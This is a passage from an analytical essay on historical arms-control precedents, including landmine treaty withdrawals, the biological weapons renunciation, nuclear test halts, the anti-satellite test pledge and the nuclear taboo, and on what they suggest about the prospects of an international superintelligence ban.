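Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) reported that all five countries gave the increased danger from Russia as their reason. Finland said it had to be ready for long and large-scale warfare. Poland told the United Nations that enemies could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Governments that had accepted one-sided restraint for years were now making the same objection that American sceptics raise to stopping AI development unilaterally.

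It is less clear that the five countries needed mines. Writing for the International Committee of the Red Cross, the heads of four Nordic Red Cross societies point out that military leaders in Estonia and Latvia had publicly called the weapons unnecessary shortly before their governments left the treaty. They also quote the Finnish government, which in its own proposal described the military significance of mines as "largely the same as before joining the Ottawa Treaty".

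The Red Cross leaders take the Finnish statement as a sign that nothing had happened to justify leaving. The statement could also mean that Finland had always thought the treaty weakened its defences, but accepted this while an invasion seemed remote. Finland had long regarded mines as useful for defending its border with Russia, and it and Poland were the last two EU members to join the treaty. On this reading, Finland had become much more likely to need mines, even though they were no more useful than before.

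The Estonian and Latvian decisions fit this explanation less well, since commanders in both countries saw no need for mines. The two governments may have wanted to show resolve or to stand with their neighbours. Evidence that mines had little military value had helped persuade governments in the 1990s, but it did not persuade frightened ones in 2025.

Ukraine, a member of the Mine Ban Treaty since 2005, cannot leave while it is at war. Members can withdraw on six months' notice, but a member at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. Ukrainian forces have used anti-personnel mines since 2022, as Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) records. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. Its foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines has given Russia an asymmetric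 advantage. In December the other members replied that the treaty allows no suspension and invited Ukraine to "further engage".

At Oslo, the negotiators refused to give the United States an easier way to withdraw from the landmine treaty. Petrova's argument would lead us to expect strong rules like this withdrawal rule when great powers do not control the text. The rule has kept Ukraine formally in the treaty, but it has not stopped Ukrainian soldiers from laying mines.

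Finland, Lithuania and Poland, which left the treaty, now plan to produce landmines. Finland's armed forces want to buy a million mines from domestic manufacturers for about €100 million, with production starting in 2028, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). That is about as many as Finland destroyed under the treaty.

### Whether the norm is dying

Membership numbers alone suggest that the norm is holding up fairly well. Only five of the treaty's 166 members left, Lebanon has since joined, and 162 states remain, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Most NATO countries are still members, including Britain, Germany and Canada. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, but about half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, so the figure is weak evidence about the effects of the European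 withdrawals.

The membership count is a weak test of the norm because most members, such as Portugal, have never had much use for mines. A better test looks only at the states for which giving up mines became much riskier militarily. Before the withdrawals, eight members had a land border with Russia. One of them, Belarus, is Russia's ally. Of the other seven, five have left, Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty, and only Norway still accepts all its obligations.

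Norway's border with Russia is short and lies in the Arctic, so the country may have less need for mines. But Norway hosted the treaty negotiations and later led the cluster munitions ban, while the five that left all joined years after the cascade. Perhaps countries that helped create a norm are more committed to it than those that joined once it was expected of them. One case can't establish this, especially since fear of Russia may explain both why the five joined late and why they left.

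Ryder McKeown's *Norm Regress* (2009) uses the reopening of the torture question in the United States after 2001 to argue that the life cycle of a norm can run backwards. In McKeown's account, revisionists inside a state publicly challenge a settled rule, and people start to weigh an option they had not previously considered. Something similar has begun in Scandinavia, where members of parliament in Denmark, Norway and Sweden have called for withdrawal from the landmine ban. Danish opposition parties described the ban as "naïve". Some governments now have to explain why they can do without mines, whereas campaigners had put the burden on governments that wanted to keep them.

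So far those governments have held firm. Denmark's foreign minister answered that it was not naive to want rules of war to apply, and in a Danish Red Cross survey 70 percent of respondents wanted mines prohibited. But parliaments are debating the norm in these terms, which means it is no longer internalised, and perhaps never was.

In *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012), Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argue that international norms without a strong enforcer decay when violations go unpunished and other states copy them. Ukraine's use of mines fits this argument better than the five withdrawals, which were lawful. Members rejected Ukraine's legal claim but imposed no penalty, understandably, since few governments would punish a country for how it resists an invasion. They did not penalise the five either. They expressed "regret" in their official report, and New Zealand,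 speaking also for four Latin American countries, complained that this was too weak. Panke and Petersohn's account also requires copying on a large scale. The Nordic Red Cross leaders blame the five withdrawals for the debates in neighbouring countries, but no further state had left by late November 2026.

The way the five states left also suggests that the norm still has some influence. Poland announced its withdrawal "with deep regret", praised the treaty and promised to go on supporting mine clearance. Such regret would do little, though, to protect civilians living near any new minefields.

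On balance, the norm has survived among states that give up little by keeping it and has largely failed among those that came to think they were giving up a lot. Russia never joined, which made this worse, because its neighbours were accepting a restraint that the enemy they feared did not share. A superintelligence ban that spread without the great powers would have this problem from the start. Even before joining, the United States and China would each be in Poland's position, facing a rival that was not bound by the ban.

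Leaving a superintelligence ban would also be faster than leaving the landmine ban. Finland had destroyed its stockpile, so if production starts on schedule, other states will have about two and a half years to respond between its notice of withdrawal and its first new mines. A country that still had its chips and engineers might resume work within days of leaving a superintelligence ban, which the exit rules in MIRI's draft are meant to prevent.

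## Whether rivals follow when a leading power goes first: biological weapons, nuclear tests and anti-satellite tests

The landmine ban spread without the great powers and failed mainly among Russia's neighbours. Sanders and Casar would instead have the United States give up superintelligence before anyone else does. Leading powers have made similar first moves on weapons several times since the 1950s. Rivals matched some of them within days or months and ignored others. After the United States renounced biological weapons, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them and then secretly built more.

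### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, even for retaliation, and limit its research to defence. He set no conditions, so the decision did not depend on Soviet actions. In February 1970 he extended it to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, and by early 1973 the United States had destroyed its stocks.

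America's biological weapons probably worked, since trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs sprayed from aircraft could infect people across very large areas. But Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) describes how few of Nixon's civilian advisers expected ever to want them. The effects depended on the weather, victims would take days to fall ill, and an epidemic might reach the attacker's own side. Nuclear weapons already deterred the attacks that germ weapons were supposed to deter. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled the president saying that if anybody used germs against America, it would reply with nuclear weapons.

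Some advisers thought the United States would be safer without the programme. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, argued that germ weapons could give poor countries a cheap means of mass killing, and that the United States, which had nuclear weapons, had every reason not to show them how. Public anger over chemical and biological weapons had also grown after thousands of sheep died near an army nerve-gas site in Utah in 1968, and Nixon wanted to calm it. He kept the chemical arsenal, as well as the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. The main dissenters were the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep an offensive option.

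Britain had abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s and had been proposing a separate treaty on biological weapons since 1968. The Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons, but dropped this demand in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons. Nearly 190 states have joined. Judged by membership, no other first move by a great power has done as well. The treaty is hard to imagine without the American renunciation, since few states would have signed while the United States kept an arsenal.

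### The Soviet programme that grew after signature

The Soviet Union was expanding its own programme at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes this expansion. In 1973 the government created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories, partly to apply new genetic engineering techniques to weapons. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax and produced smallpox as a weapon.

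The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected the real cause but could not prove it. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but Russia has never opened its military biological sites to foreign inspectors.

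Nixon's example may have failed partly because many Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the American programme was continuing in secret. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, suggested in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of secret weapons work. If so, American intelligence was undermining Nixon's example. With no inspections on either side, Moscow had no good way to check whether the programme had ended.

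AEI cited the Soviet biological weapons programme as a warning against pausing AI. The case supports AEI on compliance, because the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale for almost twenty years. It is weaker evidence that stopping first is dangerous. The United States could still deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and no later president restarted the American programme, even after learning what the Soviet Union had done. The laggard did race while the leader paused, but it had little to gain. If the sceptics are right about what superintelligence could do, a rival that hid a programme for even two years might gain a decisive advantage.

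### Test halts that did not last

Governments test nuclear weapons mainly to find out whether new designs work, so a halt slows whoever still has designs to try. The Soviet Union stopped first, on 31 March 1958, when it had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin a series of its own. The United States and Britain went ahead with their tests. The Soviet Union resumed that autumn, and all three stopped in November while they negotiated a treaty in Geneva.

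The countries that had halted nuclear testing had signed no agreement to do so. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the halt, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began testing again after about two days' warning. It carried out more than fifty tests by the end of the year, including the largest explosion ever set off.

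The United States learned of the breach at once and tested underground within two weeks, but it was not ready for a series of atmospheric tests until the following April, about seven months after the breach. Foreign instruments could easily detect a large explosion but not the months of preparation before it. A ban on training superintelligence would have the same weakness if inspectors watched only for the training run, because a government could assemble the chips and engineers undetected beforehand.

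In June 1963 President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. By August the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. This is one of the clearest cases of a rival matching a first move. But both superpowers had just completed their largest series of atmospheric tests, and the treaty let them continue underground. The United States carried out more tests after signing it than before.

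Mikhail Gorbachev gave up more by going first. In August 1985 he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests, including those underground, and invited the United States to join. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) describes how Soviet military leaders resisted the halt, which Gorbachev extended several times. In July 1986 he also let American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. President Reagan still refused to stop testing. His administration replied that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, and that the United States needed to test to keep its warheads reliable and develop new ones. The United States tested more than twenty times before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

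The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing for almost nineteen months, even though its military valued the tests, and let foreigners check, but the United States did not follow. This is evidence against the idea that a visible sacrifice will persuade a rival. The halt did have some influence inside the United States, where the House of Representatives voted in 1986 to cut off money for most tests, though the measure never became law. The scientists also showed that monitoring inside the Soviet Union was possible. Both the vote and the monitoring helped the campaign for a ban when it revived a few years later.

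### How the five main nuclear powers stopped testing

Gorbachev announced another halt to nuclear testing on 5 October 1991, this time as part of a reply to President George H. W. Bush. Eight days earlier, Bush had ordered most American short-range nuclear weapons withdrawn from service abroad and at sea. He wanted to give Gorbachev a reason to bring Soviet warheads home before the Soviet Union fell apart and lost control of them. Gorbachev responded with similar cuts, without a treaty or inspections.

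Campaigners for a superintelligence ban could fairly cite this exchange, because fear that someone would lose control of a dangerous technology led two rivals to restrain themselves within days. But these weapons had lost most of their purpose once the Soviet army began leaving Eastern Europe. Bush was also removing weapons he expected never to need, rather than giving up a contest he hoped to win.

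France suspended its nuclear tests in April 1992. That autumn the American Congress, against President Bush's wishes, passed a law that halted American tests for nine months, allowed up to fifteen more after that, and banned them from the end of September 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the halt in 1993 and kept it in place after China tested that October. In 1995 the states without nuclear weapons agreed to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, and the nuclear powers accepted 1996 as the deadline for a complete test ban. France resumed testing later that year, faced protests and boycotts around the world, and stopped for good after six of its eight planned tests.

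All five powers in the following table signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996. How much each had already learned from testing matters more than the order in which they stopped.

| State | Years of testing | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945–1992 | 1,030 |
| Soviet Union | 1949–1990 | 715 |
| France | 1960–1996 | 210 |
| Britain | 1952–1991 | 45 |
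| China | 1964–1996 | 45 |

The United States had tested more than anyone else, so a ban would preserve its lead in knowledge. Clinton also gave the weapons laboratories money for supercomputers and giant lasers to check old warheads without exploding them. Britain had been testing in Nevada, so it had to stop when the Americans did.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India and Pakistan, which had refused to sign, tested in 1998, and North Korea has tested six times. Even so, by early 2026 none of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the US, Russia, the UK, France and China) had openly carried out a nuclear explosion for almost thirty years. A worldwide network of seismic and other stations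 makes cheating risky, and it detected all six North Korean tests.

This restraint came under pressure on 30 October 2025, when President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later, his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin then asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests. In February 2026 a senior American diplomat accused China of secretly carrying out a small nuclear explosion in June 2020, which China denied. The head of the test ban organisation said its network had detected nothing consistent with a weapon test at that time, though it can miss very small explosions.

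Trump justified testing by pointing to what other countries were doing instead of claiming a right to test whenever he liked. This suggests that the norm still matters, which is how Finnemore and Sikkink interpret American excuses over landmines. But the dispute also shows how easily a halt can break down when violations may be too small to detect reliably. A government that suspects small violations may resume its own tests even if it is wrong, and Russia had begun considering its response before anyone had exploded a nuclear device.

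### A pledge not to shoot down satellites

The most recent of these first moves concerns missiles launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft to destroy a satellite. According to *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (Kimball, 2022), the United States promised on 18 April 2022 to stop destructive tests of these missiles and said it wanted to establish "a new international norm for responsible behavior in space". Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile, creating at least 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter.

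The Pentagon strongly supported the pledge. *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, a briefing by the American space-safety group Secure World Foundation, explains why the United States gave up so little by making it. Anti-satellite missiles have limited military value because everyone can see who fired them and the debris endangers the attacker's own satellites. Destroying a single satellite also matters less as countries move to large networks of them. The pledge covers only tests, so the United States may still develop these missiles and even use them in a war. Carnegie Endowment (2022) adds that since the Cold War the country had never said it intended to field a weapon built to destroy satellites.

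The United States also had a substitute for destructive anti-satellite tests, because testing missile-defence interceptors let it keep practising nearly everything except the collision with a satellite. In 2008 the US Navy destroyed a failed American satellite with a modified missile-defence interceptor, and the United States still tests similar interceptors against ballistic missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that a missile that can carry an interceptor 2,000 kilometres across the Earth can lift it to roughly 1,000 kilometres, easily high enough to reach many satellites. A satellite is often an easier target than a warhead because it follows a predictable path and carries no decoys.

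Canada was the first to follow, in May 2022, and 37 countries had followed by January 2025. Audrey Schaffer of the US National Security Council said in 2023 that a true norm would need "a critical mass of nations" to make the commitment (SpaceNews, 2023). With the United States, that makes 38 countries, about a fifth of UN members and well short of the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to tip. The pace seems to have slowed, since the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* still put the number of followers at about three dozen in October 2026.

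On 7 December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the same commitment (UN General Assembly, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). Four times as many states voted for the resolution as had made the commitment two years later. Most of the others could not carry out such a test anyway, so a pledge would not have reduced their military power. A South Korean diplomat told the conference covered by SpaceNews that these states needed time to review the domestic effects. More likely, they had little reason to hurry, because few of them faced anything like the campaign against landmines, with its victims, celebrities and deadline.

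Only four countries have destroyed satellites with missiles, and the other three did not follow the United States. China and Russia voted against the resolution, while India abstained. *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban* (Foye and Hernández, 2022), which covered an earlier vote in committee, reported opponents' argument that the measure would do little to prevent an arms race because the United States already had the capability. Pakistan, which has never carried out such a test, abstained and called the text "piecemeal". India's motives are less clear. South Asian Voices' *Strategic Ambiguity in Indian Outer Space Policy* suggests that India wanted to keep China uncertain, because it had built the weapon in response to a Chinese test in 2007 and needed the threat to be believable.

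The pledge was easy to check, so no country refused it on those grounds. The State Department called it "verifiable and attributable by many parties", and a collision that scatters thousands of fragments is easy to see. Rivals may need reliable verification before they trust each other's restraint, but it did not make the pledge attractive to China or Russia.

Even if Russia, China and India never destroy another satellite, the pledge may deserve little credit. Those three countries and the United States destroyed only four satellites in tests and other interceptions between 2007 and 2021, so several years without another would not be unusual. Arms Control Association's *Breaking the Impasse Over Security in Space* describes a decade without anti-satellite tests of any kind at the end of the Cold War, when only Washington and Moscow had carried them out. But China began testing in 2005, and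 India followed later. As when France tested a nuclear weapon in 1960, two rivals had stopped testing without settling what would happen when another country caught up.

### Rival pledges and the position in 2026

In 2004 Russia made a first move of its own by promising not to be the first to place weapons in space, and 37 countries had made the same promise by October 2025, according to Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023, since updated). The page also notes evidence that Russia may have tested weapons in orbit in 2017, 2019 and 2021. The United States told the UN's committee on disarmament that resolutions of this kind were "unverifiable, hypocritical, and must be rejected" (United States, 2025).

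Each side thus leads a group of nearly forty states in a pledge that mostly restrains the other side. Russia and China worry about American missile defences in orbit, which a ban on weapons there would stop. The American pledge targets missile tests like those Russia and China have carried out. The Lowy Institute article concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it gives up little that it values. Socialisation works poorly here because a government that refuses one norm can point to its support for the other and still present itself as responsible.

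The American pledge appears to stand. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026), published in October, describes the pledge and mentions no withdrawal, and the United States has not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008. But Congress has never made the pledge law, so any president can drop it. In July 2026, American delegates gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, none of which mentioned the pledge.

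Meanwhile the United States and China have shifted their competition to space weapons that the missile pledge does not cover, so they can keep or refuse the pledge without slowing the race. On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, acknowledged for the first time that the United States has weapons in orbit. In early December Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said that China had used a weapon from space for the first time and had tried to hide it. Meink confirmed that the United States had also tested weapons in space, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026).

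### What the leaders gave up

In most of these cases, the country that went first gave up something it valued little or already had enough of. Nixon renounced biological weapons when nuclear weapons already served the same purpose. The United States stopped nuclear tests after conducting more than a thousand, and it stopped anti-satellite tests when it already had a proven interceptor in service. Many countries followed when they too had little to lose. The rival followed when it also had enough of what it was giving up, as in 1963 and 1991, and otherwise it refused or cheated.

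An American ban on superintelligence would not fit this pattern, because the United States would be giving up a capability that it does not yet have and that no existing weapon clearly replaces. The closest parallel is Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing, which also stopped work the military still wanted, and the United States did not follow it. The campaigners' position is stronger in one respect, because Reagan did not think that American tests might destroy the United States, while a rival government that shared Miotti's view of superintelligence would have its own reason to stop.

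A Chinese government that did not share this view would have to take the American promise largely on trust. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They explain that an aggressive government would gladly make the same promise while it waited for an advantage, and that a rival would have to make sure there were no AI systems it did not know about. The Soviet reaction to Nixon suggests that even a sincere renunciation can fail to convince a rival.

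### China and the test ban

China's decision to stop nuclear tests is the best counter-example. China had carried out 45 tests against America's 1,030 and was still developing smaller warheads for new missiles. A complete ban would make it harder for China to catch up, so its military had good reason to object. Yet China signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. Alastair Iain Johnston argues in *Social States* (2008), partly from interviews with Chinese officials and experts, that concern for the country's image was a major reason. In his account, China did not want to be the state that blocked a treaty most of the world supported, and it valued being seen as a responsible major power.

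If Johnston is right, socialisation led a nuclear power to accept a real military disadvantage. This is the strongest evidence in these cases for the campaigners' hopes, and it involves one of the two governments whose support a superintelligence ban most needs. The case also shows that a first mover can wait for a rival, since the United States kept its halt on testing while China continued, and China eventually joined.

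China still seems to have stopped testing partly because it already had what it needed. It carried out seven tests between October 1993 and July 1996, while the treaty was taking shape, and these may have given its designers most of what they needed. It already had a nuclear force that could survive an attack and retaliate, and the ban would also limit new American designs. By the time China stopped, the other four had stopped too, and governments had agreed on a monitoring network. China has also never ratified the treaty. Its wish to be seen as a responsible power was probably the deciding factor, but these facts had already left it with much less to lose by stopping.

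The United States had time to wait for China to stop nuclear testing. Nearly four years passed between the last American test and China's, and nothing China learned in that time threatened the American ability to retaliate. On Gan's main assumptions, a country that stopped first on AI could wait only about a year for rivals to follow.

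## Whether a norm can restrain states that keep the weapon: the nuclear taboo and the nuclear ban treaty

The five powers that stopped testing nuclear weapons all kept them. Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison for superintelligence because the governments that own them regard them as decisive for national survival, and the US and Chinese governments see superintelligence in much the same way. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but a state gives up much less by promising not to use a weapon than by disarming. States have accepted norms against using, acquiring and possessing nuclear weapons to very different degrees.

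| Norm | What a state gives up | Where the norm comes from | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against use | The option of using nuclear weapons first | Practice and opinion since 1945 | No use in war since Nagasaki |
| Against acquisition | Building or obtaining nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | 191 parties, nine nuclear-armed states |
| Against possession | Keeping nuclear weapons or relying on an ally's | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021 | 75 parties, none of them nuclear-armed |

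### How a taboo on use grew from below

Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, argues that the norm against using nuclear weapons has become a taboo, meaning a widespread belief that using them first would be abhorrent, not just a record of non-use. Few people believed this in 1945. About 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the air force planned to drop atomic bombs on cities in any future war.

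President Truman did more than his reputation suggests to set the bomb apart from other weapons. He halted further atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki and later gave custody of the weapons to a civilian agency. In 1948 a United Nations commission grouped atomic weapons with chemical and biological ones as "weapons of mass destruction". Protest became widespread after the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, when people learned that fallout was reaching their food. From 1961 the non-aligned states, which by then had a majority in the General Assembly, passed resolutions calling for a ban on the use of nuclear weapons.

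Cold War rivalry also helped the nuclear taboo develop. The Soviet Union had the larger conventional army, so it gained by stigmatising a weapon on which NATO relied. In 1950, a communist-led organisation started the "ban the bomb" petition, which 500 million people signed, according to Tannenwald. She thinks this propaganda worked because it matched what Western activists and many non-nuclear governments already believed.

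The United States resisted the norm for about fifteen years, and its own records are Tannenwald's best evidence. In October 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that "we must manage to remove the taboo". That month the Eisenhower administration decided to treat nuclear weapons as being as available as other munitions. Dulles then argued publicly for several years that small nuclear weapons were ordinary weapons. By May 1957 he had concluded that world opinion would not accept their use in local wars, and that using them would make the United States look as ruthless as Germany once had. He mentioned the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, who thought such weapons wrong on religious grounds. In 1958 President Eisenhower told his advisers that the new thermonuclear weapons were less powerful than world opinion.

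These records are persuasive because neither man shared the taboo. Both wanted the option of using nuclear weapons, but other people's disapproval held them back. This is the kind of socialisation Finnemore and Sikkink describe, and it restrained the most powerful state in the world from using a weapon central to its defence plans. It is the best precedent campaigners for a superintelligence ban have for the weak restraining the strong. Still, Eisenhower never had to choose between respecting world opinion and losing a war he thought vital.

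Later officials seem to have held the belief themselves. Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that a country that used nuclear weapons would have "worn the mark of Cain for generations". In 1978 President Carter shelved the neutron bomb, which produced less blast than existing warheads but more radiation. Protesters had feared that a more usable weapon would blur the line between nuclear and conventional war.

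### Deterrence and prudence as rival explanations

Fear of retaliation explains why the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other, and many strategists think it is enough to explain the non-use of nuclear weapons in general. It explains less well why neither country used them in wars against countries that had none, such as the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Tannenwald adds that the superpowers reached a nuclear stalemate only in the 1960s, when a tentative taboo already existed.

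The Soviet Union could threaten American allies in Europe well before it could destroy the United States, which weakens her point about timing. Nuclear weapons were also less useful in these wars than their power suggests. In 1967, physicists advising the Pentagon, including Freeman Dyson, concluded that using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam would give the United States little military benefit and might provoke attacks on its bases.

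The political scientist Scott Sagan prefers to call non-use a "tradition" based on prudence. On this view, leaders hold back because they do not want to set a precedent that others might follow. The United States has the strongest conventional forces, so it would lose the most if nuclear attacks became normal.

A tradition and a taboo would differ most after somebody broke the rule. If states hold back only because others do, one attack could end the restraint, but if they find nuclear use abhorrent, an attack might strengthen their revulsion. Tannenwald thinks the norm could survive a single use, as long as other countries responded forcefully and without nuclear weapons. But she accepts that it is more fragile than most taboos, because the whole world would see the violation and only a few states could restore the rule.

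Russia's invasion of Ukraine has been the hardest recent test of the taboo. In autumn 2022, Russian leaders hinted at nuclear use while their army was losing ground to a country without nuclear weapons. The United States warned of catastrophic consequences, and President Xi publicly opposed both using nuclear weapons and threatening to use them. Either deterrence or the taboo could explain why Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. Xi's opposition would have mattered in Moscow even if nobody there felt any revulsion at nuclear use, because Russia depended heavily on Chinese trade.

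### What people say they would support

Tannenwald argues that public opinion was important in creating the taboo, so several researchers have tested how strongly the public holds it. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) told a sample of Americans that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a site in Syria. Respondents chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike that would kill the same number of civilians. When both were equally likely to succeed, 19 percent preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of success and the conventional one only 45 percent, 51 percent preferred the nuclear strike. People who opposed nuclear use mostly worried that it would set a precedent for attacks on the United States or its allies. That concern fits Sagan's tradition of non-use better than it fits a taboo.

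Sagan and Valentino used a harsher scenario in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In it, the United States is fighting a ground war against Iran that would kill another 20,000 American soldiers, but it could end the war sooner by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and killing 100,000 civilians. About 56 percent of respondents preferred to drop the bomb, and 48 percent did when the death toll was 2 million. Roughly two-thirds preferred the attack when conventional bombing would cause the same 100,000 deaths, so using a nuclear weapon lowered support by only about 11 percentage points.

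*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger version of the Iran experiment, with 2,957 American adults recruited online. The researchers varied how many American soldiers would die if the war continued, from no number mentioned to 40,000. Support for a nuclear strike rose with the number, and even 100 expected deaths produced significant support for a strike that would kill 2 million people. Respondents later compared that strike with one that would kill 100,000, and some who had been appalled by the smaller strike came to accept it as the lesser evil.

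Disapproval from abroad may also be weaker than American officials once feared. NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper for President Truman, predicted that foreigners would object to American nuclear use more than Americans would. Schwartz (2024) tested this idea with surveys in the United States and India. According to a summary in Lawfare, between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear use by a foreign country, and support was no lower when an ally or partner carried out the attack than when their own government did. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation played little part in the answers.

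Other research suggests that these surveys understate the taboo. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that respondents react to invented scenarios with no real political stakes. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), repeated the part of the Iran study about conventional bombing and added questions on law and ethics. They concluded that a strong majority of Americans would probably oppose such an attack in real life. The public also does not decide on nuclear use. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examines records of Cold War games in which American officials and officers acted out crises, and finds that the players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

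The surveys are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that ordinary people find nuclear use unthinkable than against the claim that leaders feel restrained. They also suggest that support for a superintelligence ban, even if it looks solid in a poll, could fall once people have to weigh the ban against a loss to their own side.

### How most states came to forgo the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, 2026), is part of the reason the number is so low.

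The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids all other members to acquire any. In return, the other members gained access to civilian nuclear technology under international inspection, and the five promised to pursue disarmament. Many states without nuclear weapons also wanted protection, which the treaty does not guarantee. The United States had already promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary. In 1978 the nuclear powers gave conditional assurances that they would not use nuclear weapons against members that had none.

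The United States also used pressure. When South Korea and Taiwan began secret weapons programmes in the 1970s, it threatened to withdraw support, and both backed down. The norm against acquiring nuclear weapons has therefore spread mainly through interest and pressure, as the third view predicts, though it also gives governments a respectable reason to refuse the bomb. It failed where the incentives were weaker. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

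Two parts of the bargain now look shaky. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) records that in May the treaty's members failed to agree on an outcome for the third review in a row. UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026) quotes a warning that nuclear powers are "simply wrong" to expect others to keep their promises if they neglect disarmament. Doubts about American protection may be more dangerous. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) finds that discussion of acquiring nuclear weapons has intensified in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea. All four have depended on American protection for decades, so their restraint may partly reflect confidence that American weapons would defend them.

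### The one-third test

States frustrated by the slow pace of disarmament wrote a treaty that bans possession for everyone. Members may never develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, according to the text reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Negotiators adopted the treaty in July 2017 with 122 states in favour, and it took effect in January 2021. Its supporters followed the landmine campaign's example and went ahead without the great powers.

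By early December 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories (Perera, 2026, *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*). Four of the parties (the Cook Islands, the Holy See, Niue and Palestine) are not members of the UN. The remaining 71 make up 37 percent of the UN's 193 members, a little more than the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect norms to tip. If signatures count as adoption, the share is just over half.

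Adoption of the nuclear ban treaty slowed after one-third of states had joined, when it should have accelerated if one-third were enough to start a cascade. The fiftieth state ratified in October 2020, and 18 more joined within two years. The 65th UN member, which took the treaty past one-third of UN membership, joined in September 2023, and only six more states have joined in the three years since. Ghana was the only new party in 2025, and Tonga was the only one in 2026 as of early December.

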